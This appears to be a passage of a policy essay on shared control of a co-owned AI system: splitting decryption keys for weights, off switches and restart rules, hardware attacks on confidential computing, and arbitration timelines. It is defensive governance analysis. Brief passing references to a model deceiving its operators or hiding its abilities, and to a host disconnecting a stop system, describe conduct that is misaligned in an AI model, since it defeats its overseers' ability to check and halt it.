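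Wu refused to leave. He was still the company's registered legal representative, and he held its seal, or chop, which authorises a Chinese company's official documents. The owners would normally have needed the seal to register his replacement. Wu also argued that the vote was void because the board had convened its meeting improperly. He reportedly hired guards to keep Arm's executives and the company's own directors out of the building, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*. Arm could not audit the business, which began to promote its own chip designs and describe itself as independent.

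This lasted almost two years. In February 2022 SoftBank abandoned a plan to sell Arm to Nvidia for up to $80 billion. The missing audit may have contributed, although competition regulators had also objected.

The owners finally got around the seal with help from officials. On 28 April 2022 Arm China registered Liu Renchen, a member of Shenzhen's political advisory committee, as its new legal representative with the city authorities. Che, of the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the dispute had ended with the apparent help of the Chinese government. The next day Arm (2022) and the other main shareholders announced that the board had unanimously appointed Liu and Eric Chen joint chief executives. The Shenzhen authorities also issued Liu a new seal and business licence, an Arm spokesperson told Goh and Lee (2022).

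Wu again refused to leave, as ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* reported, and the company's official WeChat account posted a letter of support that it said more than 430 staff had signed. But he no longer had the legal powers that had protected him. The owners' victory was still incomplete, and when Arm sold shares to the public in September 2023, it warned investors in its prospectus that it did not control Arm China.

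Shareholders with 83% of the company and seven of eight votes on the board had failed to remove one man who held the company's stamp. They needed a public authority that could issue a new stamp. In an AI project, the closest equivalents of the stamp are the administrator accounts and the digital keys that approve changes to the software. Co-owners can arrange in advance for an outside body to cancel and reissue these, but nobody can cancel a copy of the weights.

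### TikTok's American venture

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, kept legal ownership of the technology while others took custody of the American copy. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the American service or see it banned. The TikTok USDS Joint Venture took over on 22 January 2026. Three managing investors hold 15% each: the cloud company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a foreign owner as in control. The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* notes that ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to get nearly a third of the company, according to an internal memo described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Caixin Global's *With US Deal Done, TikTok Merchants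 and ByteDance Face New Challenges* (2025) puts their stake at 30.1%, which leaves 5% for everyone else.

The board has seven members, most of them American. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists Shou Chew, who runs TikTok worldwide, one executive each from Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX and the trading firm Susquehanna, and an adviser to the investment firm TPG. The seventh member, an independent director, chairs the security committee.

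TikTok's American joint venture retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. It also decides what content to remove. But ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to the venture, and ByteDance's American companies run advertising, marketing and online sales. Oracle owns part of the venture, hosts the algorithm and helps the venture review the source code for security.

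The partners have not published the licence or the shareholders' agreement, so outsiders don't know how long the licence lasts, what would allow ByteDance to end it, whether ByteDance must supply improvements, or who owns whatever the venture adds by retraining. If the licence ended, the venture might have a working algorithm in Oracle's data centre but no right to run it. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years ago, so ByteDance presumably thought it could accept losing custody.

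It is unclear how separate the two businesses are. Brendan Ballou, a lawyer suing the American government over the deal, alleges in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (2026) that they still share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance employees still receive aggregated data about American users. His clients are two investors in rival companies and an unnamed former employee who lost his job in the separation. Inspecting the code may not settle this. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, earlier security audits of TikTok stalled because there was so much code.

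The American government has accepted the arrangement. In July the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that ByteDance's 19.9% stake did not make it the venture's owner under that law. The office also reasoned that ByteDance had not developed the current version of TikTok, because the venture was retraining the algorithm. The opinion relies on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for its account of the venture's safeguards. Vought (2026) then lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

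Ballou's lawsuit was still pending in late July, when an appeals court referred the government's motion to dismiss it to a panel of judges (Vamshidhar and Ligon, 2026, *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*). Members of Congress also have doubts. Kommersant (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that TikTok representatives would answer questions on 15 December about possible Chinese influence over the algorithm. The venture's security chief was due to appear at a similar event in August, but the company pulled out.

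### How to split a key

Sponsors who don't want any one of them to hold the weights can encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, which is a very long number. They then split that number among *n* holders so that any *k* of them, but no fewer, can use it together. This is called a threshold key. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose there are three holders and any two should be able to recover the secret. To keep the numbers small, this example uses arithmetic on an eleven-hour clock numbered 0 to 10, so 12 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 7.

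1. The secret is 7. A computer picks a random number, here 5, and uses the two numbers to define the line 7 + 5*x*.
2. It gives each holder one point on the line. Holder 1 gets 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 on the clock. Holder 2 gets 7 + 10 = 17, which is 6. Holder 3 gets 7 + 15 = 22, which is 0.
3. The computer erases the secret and the random number.
4. Later, holders 1 and 2 put their points together. The line goes from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. One step back from 1 is −4, which is 7 on the clock, and they have the secret.

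Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. For each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one line passes through holder 1's point, so all eleven remain equally likely. More computing power doesn't change this. A real system uses a clock with an enormous number of hours. To require three holders instead of two, the computer replaces the line with a curve that includes an *x*² term, and to require six it uses terms up to *x*⁵.

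The sponsors also have to guard against cheating. The computer that splits the secret knows it, so whoever controls that computer could keep a copy. Cryptographic methods let the holders create the key jointly, so it never exists in one place. A holder could also supply a false point. If holder 2 claims to have 7 instead of 6, the slope looks like 6 and the secret comes out as −5, or 6 on the clock. The weights would stay locked, and holder 1 couldn't prove why. Holders can detect a false point using published check values, which the computer creates along with the points.

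### Six of the nine founders

Under MacAskill's proposal, each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the encrypted weights, if this proves technically feasible, and unlocking the weights would require two-thirds of the countries to agree. Any six could unlock the weights, and any four could prevent this by withholding their parts. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States.

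Those 28 groups could never win a vote, because the United States would have more than half the votes. Unlocking the weights would break the agreement, but the encryption would not stop them. Under the draft treaty's voting rule, the United States could also win a vote to release the weights with the help of later investors, but still be unable to release them if four founders refused to supply their parts.

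Forethought says the encryption is meant to guard against an American takeover of the data centres. Requiring American consent as well as that of other founders to unlock the weights would serve that purpose just as well. The founders could encrypt the weights twice, with one key that only the United States holds and another that any five of the other eight can use together. Neither side could then unlock the weights without the other. But the United States could also refuse to restore the model after a disaster, which would give it strong leverage. A compromise would be to split a single key into eleven parts, give the United States three and the other founders one each, and require seven to unlock the weights. The United States would need four allies, and the others could act without it only if seven of the eight agreed.

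The threshold also determines how easily the weights can be lost. If unlocking them takes six of the nine parts, a thief must steal six, but the weights stay locked for good if hacking or carelessness destroys four. Raising the threshold to eight would make theft much harder, but then losing two parts would lock the weights permanently.

MacAskill's summary includes both split keys and off switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. The draft treaty mentions neither, so a country that signed it would have no right to either protection.

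### Weights in use

A split key protects stored weights, but the computers must decrypt the weights into memory to answer a question, and a busy service keeps them there all day. Whoever controls the building may be able to copy them without holding any part of the key.

| What a partner might take | Does a split key prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The stored file of weights | Yes, unless enough holders cooperate or lose their parts to the same thief |
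| Weights in the memory of running computers | No, this depends on the hardware and the guards |
| A copy made when the holders last unlocked the weights | No, and changing the key afterwards doesn't help |
| An imitation trained on the model's answers | No, although limits on use can slow it down |
| Training methods that the engineers remember | No |

Secure hardware is the main technical way to protect weights while they are in use. A secure chip has a secret key built in at the factory, keeps data encrypted outside its protected areas, and signs a statement of which software it is running. Key holders can check that statement before sending their parts of the decryption key directly to the chip, so no person sees the whole key.

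By 2026, Nvidia had offered confidential computing on several generations of AI chips, and cloud companies rented those chips out. It is useful against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but much weaker against someone who can open the machine, and chipmakers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to the memory of servers with Intel and AMD processors, could extract the keys that such servers use to prove they are genuine. It also showed how this could undermine Nvidia's protection.

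That is a serious gap for co-owners, because the partner who hosts the machines is one of the most likely thieves. The other partners should want their own guards and cameras in the building as well as secure chips. A determined state could still overpower the guards, but it could not easily do so in secret.

### Where the computers stand

The host country can seize a data centre, cut off its electricity, or refuse visas to its foreign engineers, as Russia refused one to the chief executive of TNK-BP. MacAskill would put half of the project's computers in the United States, partly because electricity is cheaper there and partly because the United States would otherwise be unlikely to join. The draft treaty allows the other half to be in a single founding country, which would then have far more power than its votes give it.

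Dividing the computers between sites doesn't by itself divide control. If each site holds a complete copy of the model, each host can seize its copy and run it. A second copy makes the service more reliable, but it also adds a site where the partners could lose control of the weights.

The partners could instead divide the model. A large model processes text through a series of layers, so A's computers could hold the first half and B's the second. Either partner could stop the model by disconnecting, and neither could run it alone. Petals, a research project, has run large models in pieces on volunteers' computers since 2022, although its aim was to pool hardware, not to stop rivals from cheating.

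Splitting the model between A and B slows it down, because the model produces one token at a time and each has to travel from A to B and back before the next can start. If the round trip takes 30 milliseconds, no conversation can run faster than about 33 tokens a second, however good the chips are. The system can still handle many conversations at once. The split may also become less protective over time, because a partner with half the layers could try to train replacements for the rest, which would probably cost much less than building a whole new model.

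### Thor missiles and their two keys

Britain and the United States divided control of a weapon in a similar way. Under a February 1958 agreement, Britain received 60 American Thor missiles, and any launch required a joint decision. Britain owned the missiles and the Royal Air Force operated them, while American officers kept custody of the nuclear warheads. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, as Twigge and Scott (2000) describe in *The Other Other Missiles of October*. Each government sent orders through its own chain of command, so neither relied on the other to pass them on.

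The American veto was weaker than the British one. Only one American took part in each launch, so the United States could hardly have fired a missile without the British crew, but the crew might have managed without the American. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole, and engineers had to modify every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". The Americans never fitted Thor with the electronic locks they later used on other weapons.

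The need for speed also weakened the separation. The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles and fit them in a crisis. That would have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where they were, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, ready to launch in 15 minutes. An adviser had warned the American secretary of state that a single firing key would then be the only real American control, and that Britain could claim custody on the same grounds.

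Co-owners of an AI system will face similar pressure. They may agree to keep the weights locked between uses, then find that unlocking them takes a day when customers expect an answer in a second. They should therefore judge an arrangement by how it works when the system is busy. They should be especially wary of letting one partner hold a spare key for emergencies, because that partner has an incentive to declare an emergency.

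A joint decision also depends on reaching the other party. The head of Britain's Bomber Command during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 recalled trying to contact both London and the American command and finding "no one at the end of the phone", though one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact. Either way, AI partners should at least name deputies for each key holder and hold unannounced drills.

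Britain could insist on a key partly because it had paid for the missiles. In 1983 a member of the House of Lords asked what it would cost to fit a similar British safety catch to American cruise missiles. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the government replied with an estimate for the missiles themselves. A sponsor that pays for an AI project's computers will find it easier to demand a key than one that joins later.

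### Starting and stopping

Requiring two keys for a Thor missile made sense because a launch could not be reversed. Stopping an AI system is usually easier to reverse, so it can require fewer signatures than unlocking the weights or releasing a new version.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the work the company's models do across its research computers. It states that the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that the models' output also stops if the system itself goes down. Stopping by default matters even more among rival co-owners than within one company, because a partner could otherwise prevent a stop by disabling the system.

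The 35 seconds start once someone has decided to stop the model. OpenAI can let one person make that decision, but nine governments might take a week. OpenAI also controls all the computers. In a shared project, the host could disconnect the stopping system and keep the model running, so the other partners would need secure hardware or their own staff on site to make sure an order to stop took effect.

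MacAskill's off switches appear to let any founder stop the system alone. If each of nine holders had an independent 5% chance of stopping it wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful stop would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Requiring more holders to agree reduces that risk but makes a real emergency more dangerous. The last column below assumes that each holder independently has a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency in time.

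| Holders needed to stop | Chance that enough holders make a mistake in a year | Chance of stopping in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 99.97% |
| Two | 7% | 99.6% |
| Three | 0.8% | 97.5% |
| Six | About one in a million | 48% |

If two or more holders must err at the same time to cause a wrongful stop, the risk is lower than the table suggests, because one might err in March and another in October. But holders who read the same false report may all err together, and if the host is their only source of information, they may all miss an emergency. Giving the holders separate access to the system's records would help with both problems, probably more than changing the threshold by one.

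Requiring two holders seems sensible if these figures are roughly right and an hour's delay is tolerable. It also prevents a hacker who steals one country's credentials from shutting down the system. If the system may need to be stopped within minutes, a single holder should be able to pause it briefly while the others review the evidence.

The partners also need a rule for restarting. One holder can stop the system, and if six of nine must agree to restart it, any four can keep it off indefinitely. A safer rule would let one holder's pause lapse after three days unless, say, three holders sign an extension. For a model that may be deceiving its operators, the partners might prefer instead to keep it off until a tester clears it.

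Some systems could run the model only while signed permits keep arriving from the partners. This protects a partner if someone disconnects its off switch, but ordinary faults can also stop the model. If each of nine connections has an independent 1% chance of failing in any hour, a rule that requires all nine permits would stop the model in about 9% of hours. A rule that requires any six would stop it in about one hour in a million.

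### The stop as a bargaining threat

A co-owner can threaten to stop the shared system just to extract a payment. Suppose a stop costs A 10 a day in lost sales and costs B only 2, because B's hospitals can go back to an older model. If B can stop the system for up to three days, a full stop would cost A 30 and B 6, so together they save 36 by avoiding it. If A believes the threat and they split that saving evenly, A pays B 12 to leave the system on. If a stop could last 30 days, the payment would be 120.

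A short time limit is therefore the simplest protection, provided that B can't start a new stop as soon as the last one ends. The partners can also arrange for both to lose equally from a stop. If B also lost its service, had no older model to fall back on, and so lost 10 a day like A, an even split would leave A with nothing to pay. Taking the service away from a hospital would be a bad idea, but B could give up an equivalent amount of computing time instead.

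In theory, B would have no reason to bluff if it had to repay A's losses of 30 whenever a stop turned out to be unnecessary. But it would also hesitate when it was honestly worried. If B thought there was a 30% chance of real danger, it would expect to pay 21 in compensation on top of its own losses of 6, and might say nothing. A reviewer should therefore ask whether B had reasonable evidence at the time, not whether the danger proved real.

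A and B could each have the right to pause the new model for 72 hours by sending their evidence to the other and to their tester. B's hospitals and A's most critical customers would use the old version during the pause. The pause would lapse unless the tester found a reason to extend it, and neither sponsor could pause the model again on the same evidence for the next month. If the tester found that a sponsor had no reasonable grounds for a pause, that sponsor would compensate the other for its losses and need the tester's approval for any further pause that year.

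## Arbitration between companies and the problem of speed

If B pauses the new model and A demands compensation, someone has to decide whether B had reasonable grounds. Companies from different countries usually send such questions to arbitration. Neither side wants to sue in the other's home courts, both want to keep trade secrets out of public files, and courts enforce foreign arbitral awards more readily than foreign judgments. Parties filed 881 cases in 2025 under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, according to ICC (2026), and about one in eight arose from share transfers, partnerships or joint ventures. Construction and energy accounted for 43% of the cases, so this experience applies to AI co-owners only by analogy.

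### From notice to enforcement

A dispute starts with a written notice. Many agreements then give senior executives a month to negotiate, and a mediator another month or two to help them settle. Mediation is cheap relative to the sums in dispute. The disputes that companies took to the ICC's mediators in 2025 averaged about $71 million, and the median cost of a mediation was $25,900. But a mediator can't impose a settlement, so a sponsor that gains from delay can attend every session without agreeing to anything.

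The deadlines for these early steps can decide a case. A Quebec care provider had 90 days to give notice of a dispute with a health authority, but its association gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim, worth about C$1.2 million, without considering its merits. A Superior Court of Quebec judge rejected the argument that the award should be annulled because such a deadline was contrary to public policy, but he annulled it for another reason (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026).

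If talks fail, the claimant files a request for arbitration and the parties choose a tribunal. When there are two sponsors, each usually names one arbitrator, and those arbitrators or the institution choose a third to preside. This method doesn't work with three or more sponsors, because sponsors with different interests would have to share a nominee, so the institution may have to appoint the whole tribunal. The parties then exchange arguments, documents and witness statements, and the tribunal holds a hearing. Meanwhile, either side can ask for an interim measure, a temporary order that governs the parties' conduct until the tribunal decides the case.

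The tribunal's decision, called the award, is final. Judges can annul it for a serious procedural defect but can't reconsider the merits, even if the reasoning is "surprising, or even legally tenuous", a phrase the Superior Court of Quebec quotes from an earlier case.

If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can take the award to a court wherever the loser has assets. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign awards with few exceptions. A court may refuse if the arbitration agreement was invalid, the loser had no chance to present its case, or the tribunal ruled on matters outside the dispute or departed from the agreed procedure. It may also refuse if its country's law doesn't allow arbitration of the subject, if enforcement would violate that country's public policy, or if a court at the seat (the arbitration's legal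 home) has set the award aside. A sponsor that belongs to a state may also have immunity.

### What a tribunal can order

A tribunal can award damages, declare which version of the model's specification is in force, forbid A to release a new version, or order A to give B's engineers the logs. An award of damages is the easiest to enforce, because a court can seize A's bank accounts or its shares in the venture. Orders to do something are harder to enforce, because a court has to threaten fines or harsher penalties until someone obeys, and it needs power over a person who is able to obey.

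An order to delete a copy of the weights is a particularly weak remedy, because A can certify the deletion and keep another copy on a drive that nobody else knows about. The contract could set a payment for breaking such an order, but if a secret copy is worth 50 to A and B has a 20% chance of discovering it, the payment must exceed 250 before A would lose on average by cheating. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce agreed sums that are out of proportion to the interest they protect, so the partners should record why they chose the figure.

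No order can recall published weights. A tribunal can forbid A's engineers to use B's training methods elsewhere, but B would struggle to prove a violation. The tribunal's orders also bind only the parties to the arbitration agreement. If A moves the model to a sister company, or rents computers from a cloud provider that never signed, the tribunal generally can't give orders to either company. B would have to go to court, perhaps in several countries at once.

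### Danone against Wahaha

In 1996 the French food company Danone and a Hong Kong investment bank set up joint ventures with Wahaha, a drinks company from Hangzhou, China. Danone later bought out the bank, which gave it 51% of the ventures, but it let Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, run the business. Wahaha had promised to transfer its trademark to the venture, but the Chinese trademark office did not approve this, so in 1999 the partners signed an exclusive licence instead.

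Over the following years, Zong and people close to him built a group of companies outside the venture that sold the same kinds of drinks under the same brand. Some had owners in offshore tax havens. Danone objected that these companies competed with the venture and used its distributors. In December 2006 Zong agreed to sell Danone 51% of them for 4 billion yuan, about $500 million. The following April he publicly rejected the deal as unfair, and the partnership broke down.

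Danone began arbitration in Stockholm in May 2007, as the joint venture contracts provided. But the arbitration clause did not cover everyone involved in the outside businesses, and in June Danone sued companies linked to Zong's wife and daughter in Los Angeles, claiming more than $100 million. Zong resigned as the venture's chairman that week. Wahaha began a second arbitration in Hangzhou over the trademark and won in December, when the tribunal found that the old agreement to transfer the trademark had ended. A local court upheld the result in 2008. In other Chinese cities, Wahaha's side sued directors appointed by Danone for also sitting on the boards of competing drinks companies, and won some of those cases. Danone meanwhile persuaded courts in the British Virgin Islands and Samoa to freeze the offshore owners' assets and put receivers in charge of them.

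The French and Chinese governments encouraged a truce at the end of 2007, but talks had failed by the spring. The California court eventually decided that Danone's claim belonged in China. On 30 September 2009 the companies announced a settlement under which Danone would sell its 51% to its Chinese partners and all the proceedings would end. Press reports put the price at around €300 million, less than Danone had agreed to pay for half of the outside companies. Later reports said that the Stockholm tribunal had found for Danone. Danone was already leaving by then, so the finding can't have been worth much except as leverage.

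The lawyer Steven Dickinson argued in *Danone v. Wahaha* (2007) that Danone had relied on its 51% and neglected day-to-day control. That seems right, but the way the contracts were drafted also made things worse. A co-owner of an AI system in Danone's position would find its partner running a copy of the model through another company, with the same engineers and customers. It could reduce the risk by making every affiliate that will have access to the weights sign the arbitration clause. It should also insist on one tribunal for all the related contracts, including licences, and complete any transfer of rights before paying. These measures would have spared Danone some of its parallel cases, but it would still have needed a manager in Hangzhou to exercise day-to-day control.

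### Two years is a long time in AI

The Danone dispute took nearly 29 months from the first filing to the settlement, which is ordinary for a large arbitration. HSF Kramer (2025) reported that ICC cases ending with a final award in 2025 had lasted a median of 23 months and an average of 27, up from 22 and 26 the year before. Tribunals often add to the delay by submitting draft awards late. The ICC expects a draft from three arbitrators within three months of the last hearing or written argument, and from a sole arbitrator within two, but only 51% of draft final awards in ordinary cases arrived on time.

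AI changes a great deal in that time. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's data for 2026 show that length growing about tenfold a year, which means that it doubles about every 3.6 months. After *t* months it has therefore grown by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6).

The change is about tenfold over a one-year case, about a hundredfold over a two-year case, and 84-fold over the ICC's median of 23 months. If A and B went to arbitration today over the release of a model, the tribunal would probably rule in late 2028, after both had stopped using it.

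The comparison is limited because METR's measure covers tasks with checkable answers, and a model that completes tasks a hundred times longer isn't a hundred times more useful or dangerous. Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

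The projection also assumes that the trend continues. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. If that error affected every model equally, it would cancel out in year-to-year comparisons. But small errors in the doubling time compound, so a doubling time 10% longer gives a two-year growth factor of about 67, and one 10% shorter gives about 170.

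Delay does the most harm to disputes about what to do with a particular model, because a ruling only helps while the model is still useful. By contrast, if A underpaid B's share of revenue in 2026, A will still owe the shortfall in 2028, with interest.

### Faster procedures

Arbitration can be fast. The TNK-BP tribunal ruled against BP's deal with Rosneft ten weeks after the companies announced it, because the question was narrow and both sides needed an answer. Several procedures are designed to make such speed routine. The last column of the table below assumes, for illustration, that the commercial value of releasing a model halves every six months.

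| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length meanwhile | Value left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency arbitrator | 15 days | 1.1 times | 94% |
| Construction dispute board | 84 days | 1.7 times | 73% |
| Expedited arbitration | 6 months | 3.2 times | 50% |
| Ordinary ICC arbitration, median | 23 months | 84 times | 7% |

An emergency arbitrator is a single person the institution appoints to decide a request that can't wait for the full tribunal. The ICC received 30 applications for one in 2025. Emergency arbitrators issued 25 orders, granting the request fully in six cases, granting it partly in four, and dismissing it in 15. A sponsor that wants a release stopped should therefore not count on this route, especially if its only evidence is engineers' suspicions. It will do better if the contract states that releasing an untested version justifies a temporary order.

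Winning an emergency order may not prevent a transfer of assets. In October 2020 an emergency arbitrator in Singapore told the Indian retailer Future to halt the sale of its shops to Reliance because the sale conflicted with Amazon's contractual rights. Future disputed that the order was enforceable, and India's Supreme Court did not settle the point in Amazon's favour until August 2021. Reliance still began taking over hundreds of the shops in February 2022, having acquired the leases when Future fell behind on rent. An AI system's weights can be transferred faster than shops, so even a shorter delay in enforcement could leave a co-owner unprotected.

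Under the ICC's expedited procedure, a sole arbitrator normally decides the case and must issue the award within six months of the first case management conference, which takes place some time after the request for arbitration. In 2025, 65% of the 130 final expedited awards were issued on or around the deadline, and 37 were more than a month late. That is a real improvement on 23 months, although these are mostly smaller cases. The procedure applies automatically only to claims of up to $4 million under agreements signed since June 2026, but parties can choose it for claims of any size. A and B should probably choose it for disputes about a release and keep three arbitrators for disputes that could end the partnership. In June 2026 the ICC also introduced a "highly expedited" version.

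### Standing boards from construction

Large building projects have a similar problem, because a contractor can't leave a tunnel half dug for two years while lawyers argue over who pays for unexpected rock. Many contracts therefore set up a dispute board, usually one or three experienced people who join at the start, visit the site regularly and read the progress reports. Under the widely used contracts of FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, the board has 84 days to decide a dispute. Both sides must comply at once, even if one gives notice that it will go to arbitration.

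In *Analysis of Dispute Review Boards Application in U.S. Construction Projects from 1975 to 2007* (2010), Menassa and Peña-Mora found that about half of the projects with boards never sent them a dispute, and that boards settled more than 90% of the disputes they heard. The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes the method, has said that about 98% of disputes brought to a board go no further.

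These figures probably overstate the boards' effect. Partners who agree to pay for a board may be more cooperative to begin with, and many disputes would have settled anyway. Parties withdrew 346 ICC arbitrations in 2025 and ended another 45 with agreed awards, compared with 444 final awards, so by a rough count nearly half ended without a contested final decision even in arbitration. Still, a board that already knows the project can act in weeks, and its presence may deter claims that people would be embarrassed to defend.

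An AI board could include a lawyer, a machine learning researcher and someone from the field where the model is used. It would need standing access to the training records and a briefing before each large training run. It could then quickly decide whether A owed B more computing time or whether a delay was B's fault. The construction industry's principle of "comply now, argue later" suits those disputes, because one partner can repay the other if a tribunal later disagrees. The same principle would be dangerous for publishing the weights, so a board's decision to publish should take effect only after the time for a challenge has passed.

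### When an arbitrator must pick one offer

Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged, is quick because the decision is simple. American baseball has used it for players' salaries since 1974, and most players and clubs settle before the hearing. Ordinary arbitrators, by contrast, may split the difference, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

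How far the method restrains the parties depends on how well they can predict the arbitrator. Suppose A and B disagree over a licence fee, and both think the fee the arbitrator considers fair is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. The arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the fee it considers fair. If B offers 40 and A demands 60, A wins half the time and gets 50 on average. If A demands 70, it wins only when the fair fee is above 55, a quarter of the time, and its average falls to 47.5. Demanding 50 also gives 47.5. So A demands 60, and by the same reasoning B offers 40.

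If the fair figure could lie anywhere between 30 and 70, the best offers would be 70 and 30, so the gap between them would be as wide as the uncertainty. Baseball clubs can look up what similar players earn, but nobody has a list of prices for exclusive hospital data or early access to a leading model. AI sponsors should therefore expect final offers to be further apart than in baseball, at least until a market provides comparable prices.

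The laboratory evidence for final-offer arbitration is also less favourable than the usual argument for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1992) compared pairs of people bargaining under different rules, with the same uncertainty about the arbitrator. Pairs under final-offer rules failed to agree at least as often as pairs under conventional arbitration. The method may still be worth using for speed, but A and B shouldn't expect it to make them more reasonable.

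### While the case is pending

Even a quick arbitration needs a rule for what happens to the model until the award is made. That rule can matter more than the award, because a sponsor that gets its way for two years has often already achieved its aim.

Freezing everything favours B when the dispute is about releasing a new version, and A when it is about withdrawing an old one. Letting the operator use its own judgement favours the operator. Switching off both versions favours whichever sponsor has another model to use instead. Releasing the version to a limited group and holding the revenue in a neutral account divides the advantage more evenly, but the sponsor with more cash can wait longer for its share. Following the independent tester's latest finding favours neither partner in advance, unless they are disputing that finding.

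"Keep things as they are" is ambiguous for a model that changes every week. A may take it to mean continuing the weekly updates, while B may take it to mean keeping the current weights. Stopping updates leaves security flaws unfixed, but continuing them lets A gradually turn the old version into the disputed one. The agreement should allow security repairs and leave all other changes to the tribunal. It should also require the operator to store a sealed copy of the disputed version and its logs so that the arbitrators can examine them.

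Tribunals usually weigh the harm on each side. The American law professor John Leubsdorf proposed a way to do so in 1978, and Judge Richard Posner later put it in algebra. Applied here, a tribunal would stop the release if

*p* × *H*_B > (1 − *p*) × *H*_A,

where *p* is the chance that B will win the case, *H*_B is the harm to B if the release wrongly goes ahead, and *H*_A is the harm to A if the order wrongly stops it. Only harm that nobody can put right later counts.

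Suppose B seeks an interim order to stop a release and has a 30% chance of winning the case. A wrongful release would do irreparable harm of 100, and a wrongful stop would permanently lose A customers worth 2 a month. The expected harm is then 30 if the tribunal refuses the order and 1.4 for each month the order lasts. A one-month order is therefore justified, but A's expected harm exceeds B's after about 21 months and reaches 32.2 by month 23, the length of an ordinary case. Interim orders about AI should therefore expire after a month or two unless the tribunal renews them on fresh evidence. If B has to deposit money to cover A's losses, A's irreparable harm (*H*_A) shrinks and the order can reasonably last longer, but a sponsor with less cash might then be unable to ask for one.

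### An AI as the judge

If human tribunals are too slow, the sponsors might let an AI system decide. The American Arbitration Association and its international division opened a limited version of this in November 2025, an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool from a major institution to generate awards, and reports that its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

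Both parties must opt in to the system. It summarises their arguments, and they check that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary and issues, according to an AAA-ICDR (2025) leaflet. The association plans to extend the system to other industries and larger claims. The system would suit A and B's disputes over invoices. It is a poor match for their dispute over the new model because that dispute depends on witnesses and expert evidence, and there is no body of past awards on whether a model hides its abilities.

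The Quebec case shows how such an award can fail in court. The arbitrator dismissed the care provider's claim, citing an article, three court decisions and an earlier award, none of which existed. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports his explanation that he had written the reasoning himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and failed to check them. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his decision. In April 2026 the court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, so they had to start again 19 months after the notice of arbitration.

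The judge accepted that an arbitrator may use AI as he would use a law clerk, and left room for awards with minor errors or peripheral AI use to survive. The invented sources mattered so much because the award cited no other legal authorities. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the ground for annulment closely matches one in the New York Convention, so courts elsewhere could refuse to enforce a similar award, but national laws differ. In England the challenger would have to show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice. In France only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator, which makes Paris an unwise seat for partners who want an AI to decide. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) identify due process and enforceability as the main legal difficulty for AI arbitrators.

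These legal obstacles might matter less if models were good at judging the questions that AI co-owners will dispute, but the little evidence available is discouraging. METR had models score philosophical arguments in the same round of tests in which they failed to design a useful evaluation. Newsroom America reports that the models scored the arguments less well than humans did.

Scoring philosophical arguments resembles the task A and B would give a judge, though it isn't the same as deciding a legal dispute. The judge would have to weigh two plausible arguments about safety when nobody can look up the answer. Models that write excellent software have not shown that they can do this.

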